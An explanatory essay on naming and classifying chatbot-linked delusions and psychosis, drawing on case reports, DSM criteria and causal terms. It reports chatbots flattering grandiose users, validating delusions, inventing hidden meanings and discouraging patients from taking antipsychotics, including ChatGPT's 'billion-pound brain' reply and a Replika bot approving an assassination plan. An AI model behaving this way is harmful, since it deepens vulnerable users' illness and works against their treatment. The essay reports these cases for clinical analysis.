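The group first posted its work in 2025 as a preprint called *Delusions by design?* The title uses both "delusions" and "psychosis", since the rest of it suggests that everyday AIs "might be fuelling psychosis". The abstract mentions "so-called 'AI psychosis' or 'ChatGPT psychosis'", suggesting that the authors already doubted the popular names. Sapatkin reports that the preprint was last edited on 22 August 2025 and drew on 17 cases from news articles published between April and June.

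*Delusions by design*, a conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), keeps the preprint's title but uses "AI-associated delusions" in the text. It came out on 31 July 2026, four months after the Lancet article, but it covers about 15 cases and the article covers 20, which suggests that the abstract was written much earlier. The Lancet article's title no longer contains the word "psychosis".

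The authors were cautious about cause from the start. The strongest word in the preprint's title, "fuelling", could describe worsening an illness that had already begun, and the title qualifies it with "might be". The abstract says it is not clear whether chatbots have produced, or can produce, "de novo psychosis in the absence of pre-existing vulnerability". Valethrum reports that the published paper also leaves this question open.

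The conference abstract goes further, concluding that current evidence points to the reinforcement of delusional beliefs "rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia". Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out new psychosis, because a previously healthy person could have a brief psychotic episode, recover fully and never meet the criteria for schizophrenia.

Sim went well beyond the authors' position in writing that cases "were only confirmed in individuals who were already vulnerable". The authors said they did not know whether a chatbot could cause psychosis in someone who was not already vulnerable. They could hardly have confirmed that everyone in the 20 news stories was vulnerable, and Pollak says that most of the people in the early reports had no established diagnosis of psychosis.

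### Why "delusions", and why "associated"

The group chose "delusions" because of the symptoms. Morrin told Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that he saw clear delusions in the preprint's 17 cases but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking he would expect in a more chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia.

Pollak gives the same reason in more detail. He points out that psychosis is a syndrome, and that most of its signs other than delusions were missing in the early chatbot cases. The reports described elaborate systems of belief that had developed over weeks or months of conversation. Calling this "psychosis" would lead a doctor to expect symptoms that the patient might not have.

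He thinks the difference could affect treatment. If a patient has delusions and little else, he would rather try behavioural or cognitive approaches, such as reducing chatbot use, before routinely turning to antipsychotic drugs. This is a clinical opinion not based on a trial, and he acknowledges that health services rarely offer urgent talking therapy. He also knows of patients who began with delusions alone and later started to hallucinate. *Playing with the dials of belief*, by Morrin and colleagues including Pollak, advises that acute delusional states need the standard care for psychosis.

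Tong and colleagues interpret the same collection of cases differently. They agree that hallucinations are uncommon but emphasise that many of the beliefs are bizarre, that people's behaviour changes drastically and that some people withdraw from others. They think this looks more like schizophrenia than delusional disorder, in which a person usually functions fairly well. This is partly why they kept "psychosis" in their term.

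The term uses the word "associated" because nobody knows what the chatbot contributed, Karthik Sarma explains in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He calls the link between psychosis and chatbot use a "chicken and egg" problem.

Sarma, however, uses "AI-associated psychosis", a term Morrin and Au Yeung have also used. Like the Lancet group's term, it leaves open whether AI is the cause, but it doesn't limit the condition to delusions. A clinician can accept "AI-associated" but reject "delusions", or the reverse.

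Pollak has reservations about the term he helped to introduce. He says that "delusion" slightly understates what happens, because it would be hard to say whether one of these people has one false belief, six or twelve. He thinks they are living inside a whole story. He also worries that psychiatrists will argue endlessly over whether these are "really" delusions while chatbots change the beliefs of far more people who never become ill.

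### From timing to co-construction

According to valethrum, the Lancet paper defines AI-associated delusions by their timing, without specifying what the chatbot did. What a person believes, how firmly they believe it or how the belief develops must be "temporally associated with sustained interactions with AI".

The term excludes people who have delusions about AI but do not use it. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose delusions involved AI but whose records contained no evidence that they had used a generative AI system. AI appears to have featured in their delusions as radio or satellites did in those of earlier patients.

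In June 2026, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin defined "AI-associated delusions" differently, as persistent false beliefs that are "actively co-constructed and elaborated through sustained AI interaction". Under this definition, the exchange with the chatbot must have helped to build the belief, so a belief that only coincides with chatbot use does not qualify.

In one case that Augustin and colleagues describe, a man asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It praised him for being observant and claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The chatbot supplied much of the detail for a suspicion he already had.

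A case from Canada meets the timing definition but not the other. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed first-episode psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah", which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

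The doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and he agreed to limit his use of the chatbot. Over about three months, his delusions became less intense as he spent less time with Noah and more time in a support group.

His conviction and his chatbot use decreased together, so the case fits the timing definition. But on the published facts, he and the chatbot did not construct his delusion together. He already had his delusion about coded messages when he was referred for treatment, before he was spending his evenings with the chatbot, and nothing in the report suggests that Noah added to the messages or the mission. Noah did endorse his belief about chemicals, but the doctors describe this as a belief he already held and do not call it a delusion.

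The timing definition would still apply if the injections were entirely responsible for his recovery, because it doesn't depend on why his conviction fell. The co-construction definition requires a particular kind of contribution from the chatbot. Noah may well have prolonged this man's illness by turning him against his medication, which the doctors think probably contributed to his poor response. That would be a harm, but it would not make his delusion "AI-associated" in the June 2026 sense.

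Saying that a chatbot helped to build a belief is a weaker claim than saying it caused the illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in total over six nights and talked intensively to ChatGPT. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

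He later gave the doctors a transcript. When he asked whether he could become a billionaire by sharing his insights, ChatGPT told him that he had "a billion-pound brain". It occasionally urged caution, for example by advising him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Mostly, though, it supported his grandiose ideas, and it discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the hospital had prescribed.

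A reader of this transcript could reasonably say that the chatbot elaborated his delusions. Shah and Morrin nevertheless consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and describe any contribution from the chatbot as speculative. A chatbot can supply the wording and detail of a delusion in someone who would have become psychotic anyway.

Even so, "co-constructed" is a causal claim, because it means that the chatbot's replies helped form the belief. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that no reported case has established a causal relationship between AI use and the development of delusions. They leave open whether AI triggered the delusions, amplified them or "was merely incorporated into an evolving psychotic process". In the last case, the belief would not be co-constructed and their definition would not apply. A doctor who followed the definition strictly would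 have to establish that the chatbot helped form the belief before using the term, even though "associated" was meant to leave that question open.

Augustin and colleagues have a good reason to want the narrower definition, because they propose a mechanism, the "amplification spiral", and need cases in which it could have operated. Pollak says that in at least two-thirds of the cases his group sees, much of the delusion's content seems to have come from the AI first. If published data confirm that figure, it will be strong evidence that chatbots do more than repeat what users tell them. But the timing definition is far more practical for a hospital that wants to count cases before anyone has studied the transcripts.

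The Lancet paper's main title uses the cautious word "associated", while its subtitle refers to "mechanisms of delusion co-creation". Morrin and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Playing with the dials of belief* (August 2026), which describes cases "temporally associated" with long conversations in which user and AI co-construct false beliefs. They add that in most cases AI should count as a precipitating, perpetuating or contextual factor "rather than uniquely causal". This denies that the chatbot is the only cause, but no longer leaves open whether it contributes at all, since a factor that precipitates or perpetuates a delusion is one of its causes.

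### What twenty news stories can support

According to Sim, no case reports had been published when the project began. News stories were a reasonable place to start and were enough to alert psychiatrists to a possible problem, but they are much less useful for working out what is typical or who is at risk.

The 2026 review *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* says that journalists favour dramatic events, particularly deaths and court cases. The review could not independently verify what chatbots had said or people's psychiatric histories. Its percentages therefore describe a set of news reports and do not estimate risk among people who use AI.

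The same caution applies to grandiosity, which appears in 15 of the 20 stories, because nobody knows the proportion among patients. A newspaper is more likely to report on a man who applies to be pope than on one who quietly becomes convinced that his neighbours dislike him. Grandiose delusions may be especially common in people who use chatbots heavily, or the press may just report them more often.

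Medical histories are another weak point. Pollak says many early stories described people with no history of mental illness, which surprised his group so much that they doubted it. Augustin and colleagues note that such histories often come from the person concerned or from the media, and that most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up. A family may not know about a relative's drug use or earlier symptoms, or may prefer not to tell a reporter. The hospital's history of Shah and Morrin's patient revealed that he had used mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine. A journalist who had seen only his ChatGPT transcript might have reported that a chatbot drove a healthy man mad.

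Missing information also weakens the argument for "delusions" over "psychosis". A reporter may not ask directly about voices or listen for disordered speech, as a psychiatrist does, so a news story that does not mention hallucinations is poor evidence that there were none. The two clinical reports give the argument some support, since both men denied hallucinating and the 19-year-old showed no formal thought disorder. But Shah and Morrin's patient did have disorganised speech and racing thoughts, as people with mania often do.

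All 17 cases in the preprint came from three months of news coverage in 2025, and Pollak thinks a particular model then in use helps to explain why so many reports appeared at once. Chatbots have changed since, and the group's findings may partly reflect how one product behaved that spring.

The main problem with the news stories is that nobody knows how many people talk to chatbots just as intensely and stay well, so researchers cannot calculate the risk. For this reason, Pollak calls work on publicly available cases "fairly worthless" as epidemiology, and he complains that AI companies do not give researchers the access they need. His group can also draw on a large collection of cases reported to a Canadian charity, but these are self-selected too, and so severe that divorce or estrangement from family is among the better outcomes.

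Hospital records can provide an imperfect denominator. Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt and classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having AI psychosis. This is a proportion of psychiatric patients at one medical centre, not of chatbot users, and it can include only cases where someone recorded the patient's AI use.

Pollak says British emergency departments are certainly not overflowing with such patients. His group hopes to count them through a surveillance study with the Royal College of Psychiatrists.

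## Are these cases delusions only, or psychosis?

Anyone who wants to count these patients must first decide whether to look for delusions or psychosis. Morrin and Pollak chose "delusions" because psychosis is a syndrome with other symptoms besides delusions, and the reported cases rarely show them.

In the September 2025 *WIRED* article that O'Toole quotes, the psychosis researcher James MacCabe, also of King's College London, called "AI psychosis" a misnomer and said that "AI delusional disorder would be a better term". He accepted that some cases may meet the criteria for a psychotic episode, but he saw "no evidence" that AI influences any feature of psychosis except the delusions. He also pointed out that some patients have delusions but no other features of psychosis.

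MacCabe also co-wrote *Delusions by design*, which uses "AI-associated delusions". Unlike that term, "AI delusional disorder" is a diagnosis. A doctor can say that a patient has delusions without knowing what else is wrong. To diagnose delusional disorder, the doctor must also check how long the delusions have lasted and what other symptoms there are. Any mania or depression must have been brief compared with the illness as a whole, according to Empendium's *Key elements of the DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for common psychotic disorders*, which summarises the DSM's 2022 revision. Calling a case "AI delusional disorder" is therefore a stronger claim than calling it "AI-associated delusions", and needs more evidence.

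### One symptom can be enough

Under DSM-5, a psychotic disorder can involve only one kind of symptom. *Structure of the Psychotic Disorders Classification in DSM-5* (2013), which explains the manual's chapter on psychosis, lists two conditions, catatonia and delusional disorder, that involve only one of the five symptom groups. Delusional disorder, the diagnosis MacCabe prefers, is therefore a psychotic disorder.

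According to the MSD Manual's *Brief Psychotic Disorder*, delusions alone can also be enough for a diagnosis of brief psychotic disorder if they last at least a day and less than a month. Pierre and colleagues likewise treat delusions as a form of psychosis, describing their patient's illness as "new-onset psychosis in the form of delusional thinking".

So "psychosis" is not a mistake, but it could still mislead. A broken wrist is a form of trauma, yet an emergency team that hears "trauma" will prepare for something worse. Thomas Pollak worries that "psychosis" misleads doctors in a similar way, but a psychiatrist can correct for this by examining the patient. A relative who reads the word in a newspaper may just assume schizophrenia, so Pollak's concern is a better argument against using the word in public than against using it in diagnosis.

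### What doctors found when they examined patients

Au Yeung and colleagues compared the reported cases with the symptoms listed in the revised DSM-5 and ICD-11. Hallucinations were rare. Some users attributed a "voice" to text on the screen, which is different from hearing one. A few accounts described actual hallucinations after increasing chatbot use and lost sleep.

Thought disorder was not prominent either. Some users produced long, wandering texts with the chatbot, but Au Yeung and colleagues interpret these as a looping story shared by user and chatbot, not as a breakdown in the user's own thinking. That is hard to judge from a transcript, because a chatbot's orderly replies might make a confused user's messages look more coherent than they were.

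The comparison relies heavily on news stories, which can miss symptoms. John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that such stories may also leave out a family history of delusions or schizophrenia.

Doctors have published detailed accounts of only a few patients, and one of these patients had nearly all the symptoms that the press cases seem to lack. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. When she had asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions, heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and experienced her thoughts as broadcast to others. Au Yeung and colleagues had found no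 classic experiences of this last kind in the cases they reviewed.

The table compares her with three patients already mentioned.

| Case report | Delusions | Hallucinations | Speech and thought | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | Could talk to her dead brother; ChatGPT was testing her | None reported | Pressured speech, flight of ideas | Unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out |
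| Shah and Morrin | His brain had been rewired and perfected | Denied | Pressured speech, flight of ideas | Substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features |
| Aquilina | Grandiose | Voices | Pressured speech | Bipolar affective disorder |
| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | Online media sent him coded messages | Denied | No formal thought disorder | First-episode psychosis |

Pressured speech is rapid and difficult to interrupt. In flight of ideas, a person jumps quickly from one thought to the next. All four patients had delusions and only the girl is known to have hallucinated, so the emphasis on delusions is reasonable. But three of the four also had marked changes in speech. Doctors tend to write up unusual patients, so we can't tell from these cases how common any symptom is.

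Bergson and colleagues classified a larger group, 28 patients at Vanderbilt, as having AI psychosis. None had a primary diagnosis of delusional disorder. Eight had unspecified psychosis, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and three had brief psychotic disorder. One each had psychotic depression, substance-induced psychosis and schizophreniform disorder, which resembles schizophrenia but lasts less than six months.

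According to Empendium, a diagnosis of schizophrenia or schizophreniform disorder requires symptoms from at least two of the five groups. If the diagnoses were right, at least eight of the 28 patients had more than delusions.

This counts against "AI delusional disorder" but doesn't rule it out. People with delusional disorder often function well and may never see a psychiatrist, and some of the patients with unspecified psychosis may later receive the diagnosis. MacCabe could also reply that AI affects only delusions, even in patients who have other symptoms. ChatGPT might encourage the delusions of a man with schizophrenia, for example, but have nothing to do with the voices he hears. Bergson and colleagues did not track each symptom against chatbot use, so their figures cannot be used to test this. But chatbot use could cause hallucinations at least indirectly, because some of these users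 talk to a chatbot all night and severe sleep loss can cause hallucinations.

### Would "delusions" hide mania?

Shah and Morrin describe a man who had taken magic mushrooms and other drugs. On examination he was agitated, mildly irritable and over-familiar, as well as grandiose. A doctor who concentrated on delusions could miss the mood, energy and sleeplessness on which the diagnosis of mania depended. The term "AI-associated delusions" describes his beliefs accurately but omits these symptoms.

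ChatGPT's replies went beyond his beliefs. When he reported insomnia, it told him, "You're just glowing from the inside out." When he asked what mania was, it steered him away from the illness he had by replying that mania usually involves a loss of insight and treating his question as a sign of strength. It is unknown whether such replies prolonged the mania, but they give some reason to doubt that a chatbot can affect only delusions.

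His recovery also shows why the distinction matters. During two weeks in hospital, where his care plan banned ChatGPT, he began to sleep normally and his grandiose ideas receded. He later entered a private unit, where doctors at first found him hypomanic, a milder form of mania. His mood was raised and his concentration and insight were poor, but his psychotic symptoms did not return. Anyone who had checked only for delusions might have thought he was well. Shah and Morrin recommend long-term follow-up, because further mood episodes without drugs would point to bipolar disorder.

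The patient himself called it a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Unlike the researchers' terms, his mentions the drugs.

Pierre and colleagues suggest that the woman they treated had either brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep. The MSD Manual advises against diagnosing brief psychotic disorder when a psychotic mood disorder explains the symptoms better, so the choice depends on whether she was manic. Delusional disorder would not fit, because her delusions cleared in well under a month. Both "AI-associated delusions" and "AI-associated psychosis" describe her case accurately, but neither term would prompt a doctor to ask about mania.

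Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may already be using "AI psychosis" for mania without any psychotic symptoms, which neither "psychosis" nor "delusions" accurately describes. "AI-associated delusions" would correctly exclude those patients, but a hospital that recorded chatbot use only under that heading would miss them. Augustin and colleagues separate AI-associated delusions from "affective destabilization", or disturbed mood. That distinction makes sense for a paper about how beliefs form, but it is less useful in an emergency department, where the same patient may have both.

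DSM-5 offers a fuller way to describe such patients. *Structure of the Psychotic Disorders Classification in DSM-5* sets out eight scales, each scored from 0 to 4, for the five groups of psychotic symptoms plus cognition, depression and mania. The man who took mushrooms would probably score high for delusions and mania and zero for hallucinations. The 19-year-old Canadian who received coded messages would score high for delusions, and the published report describes no signs of mania.

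### Beliefs that are not fixed

The narrower term, "delusion", can also be too strong. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every evening and half believes it is conscious. She sleeps and works as usual, sees her friends, and can explain why she might be wrong. She is clearly not psychotic, and she doesn't have a delusion either, because her belief is not fixed.

Her belief is not very unusual. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults said that AI systems are already conscious. They also cite a study of 3,500 people in ten countries, 68% of whom rated GPT-4o as human-like. People were impressed by the flow of the conversation and the chatbot's apparent grasp of their point of view, rather than by any theory of consciousness.

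Morrin and colleagues place many users in a "subclinical zone", where ideas gradually seem more convincing and important. Some users have a sense of revelation, or feel that some great meaning is about to become clear. Morrin and colleagues say this second feeling can resemble the "delusional mood" that sometimes precedes psychosis, but they do not regard such experiences as necessarily unhealthy.

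If the woman became distressed or began to arrange her life around the chatbot's supposed wishes, a doctor might consider attenuated psychosis syndrome. DSM-5 lists this as a condition for further study. The syndrome covers weaker forms of psychotic symptoms in people whose reality testing is still fairly intact. Calling her idea an "AI-associated delusion" at that stage would overstate her certainty.

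An argument reported in *Futurism*'s *Chatbot on the Brain* has the same problem. The psychologist Derrick Hull described a user who lost his certainty "immediately", and said that this does not happen in schizophrenia or other psychotic experiences. *Futurism* concluded that such users have delusions but not necessarily psychosis. But a delusion, by definition, persists despite contrary evidence. If evidence ended this man's certainty, his case counts against the term "delusion" as much as against "psychosis".

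Nielsen and Osler would object to treating a delusion as a small, separable part of psychosis, since they see a false belief as only the visible part of a deeper change. If they are right, a person with a true delusion has already undergone that change, and replacing "psychosis" with "delusions" makes the condition sound more limited than it is. Their view would also mean that many chatbot users with odd beliefs have neither delusions nor psychosis, because they remain anchored in ordinary life.

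### Form, content and circumstance

Nielsen and Osler's other objection is that delusions don't form a single disorder just because they are all about AI. They base this on Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. If two patients have delusions about a chatbot, one with schizophrenia and the other with mania, a doctor has to look at the whole pattern of symptoms around the delusion to tell them apart.

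The term "AI-associated delusions" avoids part of this objection. "Delusions" specifies a form, and "AI-associated" describes the circumstances in which the belief developed, not its content. Tom Millar's theory of fusion energy was not about AI, but it could count as an AI-associated delusion because he developed it with ChatGPT.

The term "AI-associated delusions" still covers patients with many different illnesses. That need not matter if doctors use it like "postoperative fever", which names a symptom and the circumstance in which it occurs. Doctors don't assume that all patients with a fever after surgery have the same disease, so they look for the cause in each case. Nielsen and Osler's objection would apply again if people began to speak of AI-associated delusions as an illness in its own right.

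MacCabe's term is harder to defend, because "disorder" does suggest a single illness. He could reply that delusional disorder already is one, and that AI would mark a subtype of it. Empendium does divide delusional disorder by content, into grandiose, jealous, persecutory and other types. But a doctor chooses among those types only after diagnosing delusional disorder, and most of the patients described here have something else.

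For brief psychotic disorder, the manual lets doctors note whether a marked stressor was present. Doctors could similarly note chatbot use alongside any diagnosis, including bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. This would convey what "AI-associated" is meant to convey without making patients with different illnesses look alike.

Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the 20 cases in the Lancet paper were cases of acute and transient psychotic disorder, an ICD-11 diagnosis. They describe an illness that comes on suddenly, consists mainly of delusions and clears up within days or weeks. Their hypothesis fits poorly with the cases in which beliefs grew over months of conversation. But a patient with this illness would be psychotic despite having few symptoms other than delusions.

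## Caused, triggered, amplified, associated: what each word claims

A diagnosis such as mania or first-episode psychosis describes a patient's condition but not the chatbot's role in it. Doctors and reporters describe that role with words such as "caused", "triggered", "amplified" and "associated", and often use them interchangeably. The easiest way to distinguish them is to ask what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

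Imagine a man who talks to a chatbot through the night for six weeks. In June he enters hospital, convinced that he alone can save the planet. Each word implies something different about him:

- "Caused" means that without the chatbot he would never have fallen ill.
- "Triggered" means that he would have fallen ill anyway, but later, perhaps after losing his job in the autumn.
- "Amplified" means that he would have been ill in June anyway, but less ill. He might have been less certain, or recovered sooner.
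- "Associated" makes no claim about what would have happened. His conversations and his delusion simply occurred around the same time.

"Induced" normally means "caused".

Anyone who says a chatbot "caused", "triggered" or "amplified" a delusion is making a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot. Such claims are hard to establish, and psychiatrists have the same difficulty with drugs. Bramness, Hjorthøj and colleagues (2024), in *Discussing the concept of substance-induced psychosis (SIP)*, say that "the crucial question" is whether drugs can cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed healthy. Large randomised experiments might help to answer it but would be unethical. They think it is impossible to know the answer for any individual patient.

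Whether the chatbot was a cause also depends on the effect in question. If the man has had bipolar disorder for ten years, the chatbot can't have caused the disorder, but it may have caused this episode. "Without the chatbot" is ambiguous too, because he might have spent those nights asleep, on a conspiracy forum, or with a chatbot that told him he was wrong. A doctor deciding whether to take away his phone needs to consider the case where he sleeps, while the chatbot that disagrees is a more useful comparison for a developer deciding how the product should respond.

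### A vulnerable person's illness can still have a cause

Under the stress-vulnerability model, a person's vulnerability and the stress on them jointly produce psychosis. Vulnerability therefore doesn't rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause, although people often discuss it as if it did.

Suppose psychosis begins at 100 on an imaginary scale. A woman's inherited risk puts her at 70, and six weeks of sleepless, emotional conversations with a chatbot add 40, so she reaches 110 and falls ill. She would have stayed well at 70 without the chatbot, and also if her inherited risk had been only 30, because the same conversations would then have taken her to 70. Her illness needed both, so both caused it, and asking which was the real cause makes no sense.

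Which word fits depends partly on how vulnerable the person already was. Someone close to the threshold for psychosis could fall ill after almost any bad week. If a chatbot pushes that person over it, the chatbot has probably triggered an illness that would have developed anyway.

*Amphetamine-induced psychosis* (Bramness, Gundersen and colleagues, 2012) applies this model to amphetamine. It adds that repeated use may itself increase vulnerability, so a person could later develop symptoms without taking the drug. Something similar might happen to a chatbot user who gradually loses touch with friends, though nobody has shown this.

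In their 2024 review of substance-induced psychosis (SIP), Bramness and colleagues title one section "Substance use is not the cause of SIP". They point out that some of the most frequent methamphetamine users never have psychotic symptoms. In one study, psychiatric patients who tested positive for amphetamines had less of the drug in their blood than drivers whom police had stopped on suspicion of drug-driving. Family history and serious infections also raise the risk of SIP.

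This is good evidence that drugs are not sufficient to cause psychosis, but the heading doesn't follow from it. Peanuts cause allergic reactions even though most people can eat them safely. The review's more careful claim, that drug use is one risk factor among many, can be true even if a particular patient would have stayed well without the drug.

The same confusion can arise with chatbots. Morrin's group left open whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who was not already vulnerable. Even if it can't, a chatbot could still have caused the illness of the woman who started at 70.

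### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author, object

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed another way to divide the cases in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. One of them is a software engineer, one has lived with schizophrenia and one is a psychiatrist. The abstract, on the website of Torous's Division of Digital Psychiatry in Boston, sorts cases by the role that the chatbot played:

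- As a catalyst, it brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person.
- As an amplifier, it worsens psychiatric symptoms that the person already had.
- As a co-author, it takes part in developing a harmful story.
- As an object, it becomes what the delusion is about.

The paper opens with four cases that the press had grouped as "AI psychosis". Lehrer matches one case to each role in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, a blog post that followed a discussion with psychiatrists, journalists and people who say they have had the condition. In the catalyst case, a father with no psychiatric history asked a chatbot about pi and, after more than 300 hours of conversation, believed in mathematical formulas that could alter reality. In the amplifier case, an Australian woman was in the early stages of psychosis, and her symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs.

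In the co-author case, a man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. According to Nielsen and Osler, his chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika had called the plan "very wise". In the object case, a Florida man's grief at losing access to a ChatGPT character ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

Flathers, Roux and Torous hope the roles will help doctors recognise worrying patterns of use and help companies design specific safeguards. The Windsor case, for example, suggests that a chatbot should stop helping a user plan how to hurt someone, whether or not the user is ill.

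The roles overlap because they describe different things. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" describe the difference the chatbot made to the person's symptoms. "Co-author" describes what happened in the conversation, and "object" describes what the person believed. A chatbot could have all four roles, though it can't be both catalyst and amplifier of the same symptoms. In the pi case, Lehrer describes the conversation as building the delusional system, which sounds like co-authorship as well.

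The boundary between catalyst and amplifier also differs between accounts. In the abstract, a catalyst affects "previously healthy individuals", but in Torous's interview with the Harvard Gazette, the person need only have no history of psychotic illness. A woman with an anxiety disorder and no history of psychosis meets the interview's definition but arguably not the abstract's. For an amplifier, the interview's definition requires a documented history of psychosis or delusions, whereas Lehrer includes people whose first symptoms are just appearing. The Australian woman, whom the paper seems to use as an example, would fall outside the interview's definition if no doctor had recorded her early symptoms.

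Augustin and colleagues treat the two roles as separate pathways. In people who already have a psychotic illness, they think a chatbot may interact with known habits of thought, such as jumping to conclusions or seeing too much intention in what others do. For catalyst cases, they draw on how healthy people come to accept a conspiracy theory or a cult's ideology, through social influence and a lack of disagreement. If they are right, the two groups may need different help. But a doctor would first have to know which pathway a patient had followed, and the early signs of psychosis are easy to miss.

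### Torous's three patients

Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he would like doctors to ask whether AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is "AI psychosis". He described three hypothetical patients to show the difference.

One patient, who is developing schizophrenia and is already unusually suspicious, starts to say that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous classes the chatbot as the object of the delusion. He says the patient would probably develop schizophrenia even if someone took the chatbot away. So the chatbot did not cause the illness, and on these facts there is no reason to think it was a trigger either. Without the chatbot, the delusion would presumably have been about something else. But if the chatbot had agreed that it had supernatural powers, it might also have been an amplifier.

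Another patient has a diagnosed mental illness and is managing it well. Then a pretend romance with a chatbot keeps the patient awake all night, and the patient withdraws from other people. Torous says that the chatbot is now "more in an amplifier role". That is reasonable for the illness as a whole, which began long before the chatbot. But if the patient relapses and would otherwise have stayed well for years, the chatbot has caused an episode of psychosis, and "amplifier" sounds too mild. The phrase "worsened an existing illness" can mean anything from a slightly firmer belief to a relapse in which someone loses their job.

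The remaining patient was unlikely to develop the illness but showed signs of it after starting to use a chatbot. Here the chatbot is the catalyst, which Torous thinks is very rare. This definition of a catalyst is stricter than "no previous history", because a young man with no history may still have been likely to fall ill. It comes close to the counterfactual meaning of "caused".

It is also much harder to apply. A doctor can check a patient's record, but judging what was likely to happen means estimating a risk that nobody measured in advance. The estimate will also change once the patient is ill, because falling ill is some evidence of vulnerability, and a doctor who reasoned carelessly could use that evidence to explain away every catalyst case.

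Torous adds that when AI does look like the catalyst, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. The chatbot might then be a cause even if it produced nothing delusional, and all-night gaming could have had the same effect. A reminder to go to bed might help such a person even if a less sycophantic chatbot would not.

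### When psychiatrists say "induced"

Psychiatry already has a diagnosis with a cause in its name. To diagnose substance-induced psychotic disorder, a doctor has to find delusions or hallucinations and then decide whether a drug produced them. *Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5* explains how the manual's criteria apply to cannabis:

- the symptoms developed during intoxication or soon after it;
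- doctors consider the substance capable of producing them;
- an independent psychotic disorder, such as existing schizophrenia, does not explain them better;
- if they last more than a month, the doctor should consider another diagnosis.

The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and must not occur only during delirium, a state of acute confusion.

*Substance-Induced Psychosis* (Mathias, Lubman and Hides, 2008) reproduces the criteria from an earlier edition of the manual, which give examples of evidence for an independent disorder. The symptoms may have begun before the drug use or be much worse than the dose would explain, or the person may have had earlier episodes without drugs.

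Researchers have tested directly whether amphetamine can cause psychosis. Bramness and colleagues describe early experiments in which healthy volunteers took increasing doses until they became psychotic, often after 100 to 300 milligrams. The symptoms subsided within six days, and antipsychotic drugs could block the effect. Some volunteers did not become psychotic, partly because the researchers had to withdraw those whose heart rate, blood pressure or temperature rose too far.

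Psychiatrists disagree about what "induced" means for a particular patient. According to a 2024 review by Bramness and colleagues, about one in four people diagnosed with substance-induced psychosis are later diagnosed with a disorder in the schizophrenia group. For cannabis, the figure is about one in three. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or the illness may have changed. Bramness and colleagues prefer the view that both diagnoses lie on one continuum of psychosis.

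The time limit can also change a diagnosis without any new evidence about the cause. *Methamphetamine-Associated Psychosis and Criminal Responsibility* (2025) describes a hypothetical daily methamphetamine user whose psychosis lasts for more than six months after the last dose. Early on, a doctor may diagnose methamphetamine-induced psychosis. After six months, the closest diagnosis in the manual is schizophrenia or another primary psychotic illness, and there is no way to record that the drug use came first. In the United States this can affect a criminal trial, because most states allow an insanity defence based on psychosis that outlasts intoxication, but not one based on voluntary intoxication itself.

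Some researchers therefore use the newer term "methamphetamine-associated psychosis". It can cover a psychosis that lasts longer than a month, and it leaves open how the psychosis relates to schizophrenia. Mathias and colleagues had earlier suggested a broader category of this kind, "inferring association rather than causation", after finding only 49 articles with clinical data on the diagnosis, almost half of them case reports.

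The uncertainty here is different from the uncertainty about "AI-associated delusions", although this looks like a precedent for that term. The 2025 review treats it as established that methamphetamine can cause psychosis. "Associated" is useful there because doctors often can't tell what the drug did to a particular patient, or whether a lasting illness is a separate disorder. We don't yet know whether chatbots can cause psychosis.

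### Which criteria would work for a chatbot?

Timing is the easiest criterion to adapt. A drug user may not remember what they took or when, whereas a chat log normally records the order of the messages. A doctor could look for the first strange idea in the log and ask relatives when they first noticed a change. But the drug criterion depends on intoxication, which begins and ends. Daily chatbot use has no clear equivalent, and psychosis often develops too gradually for anyone to name the day it started.

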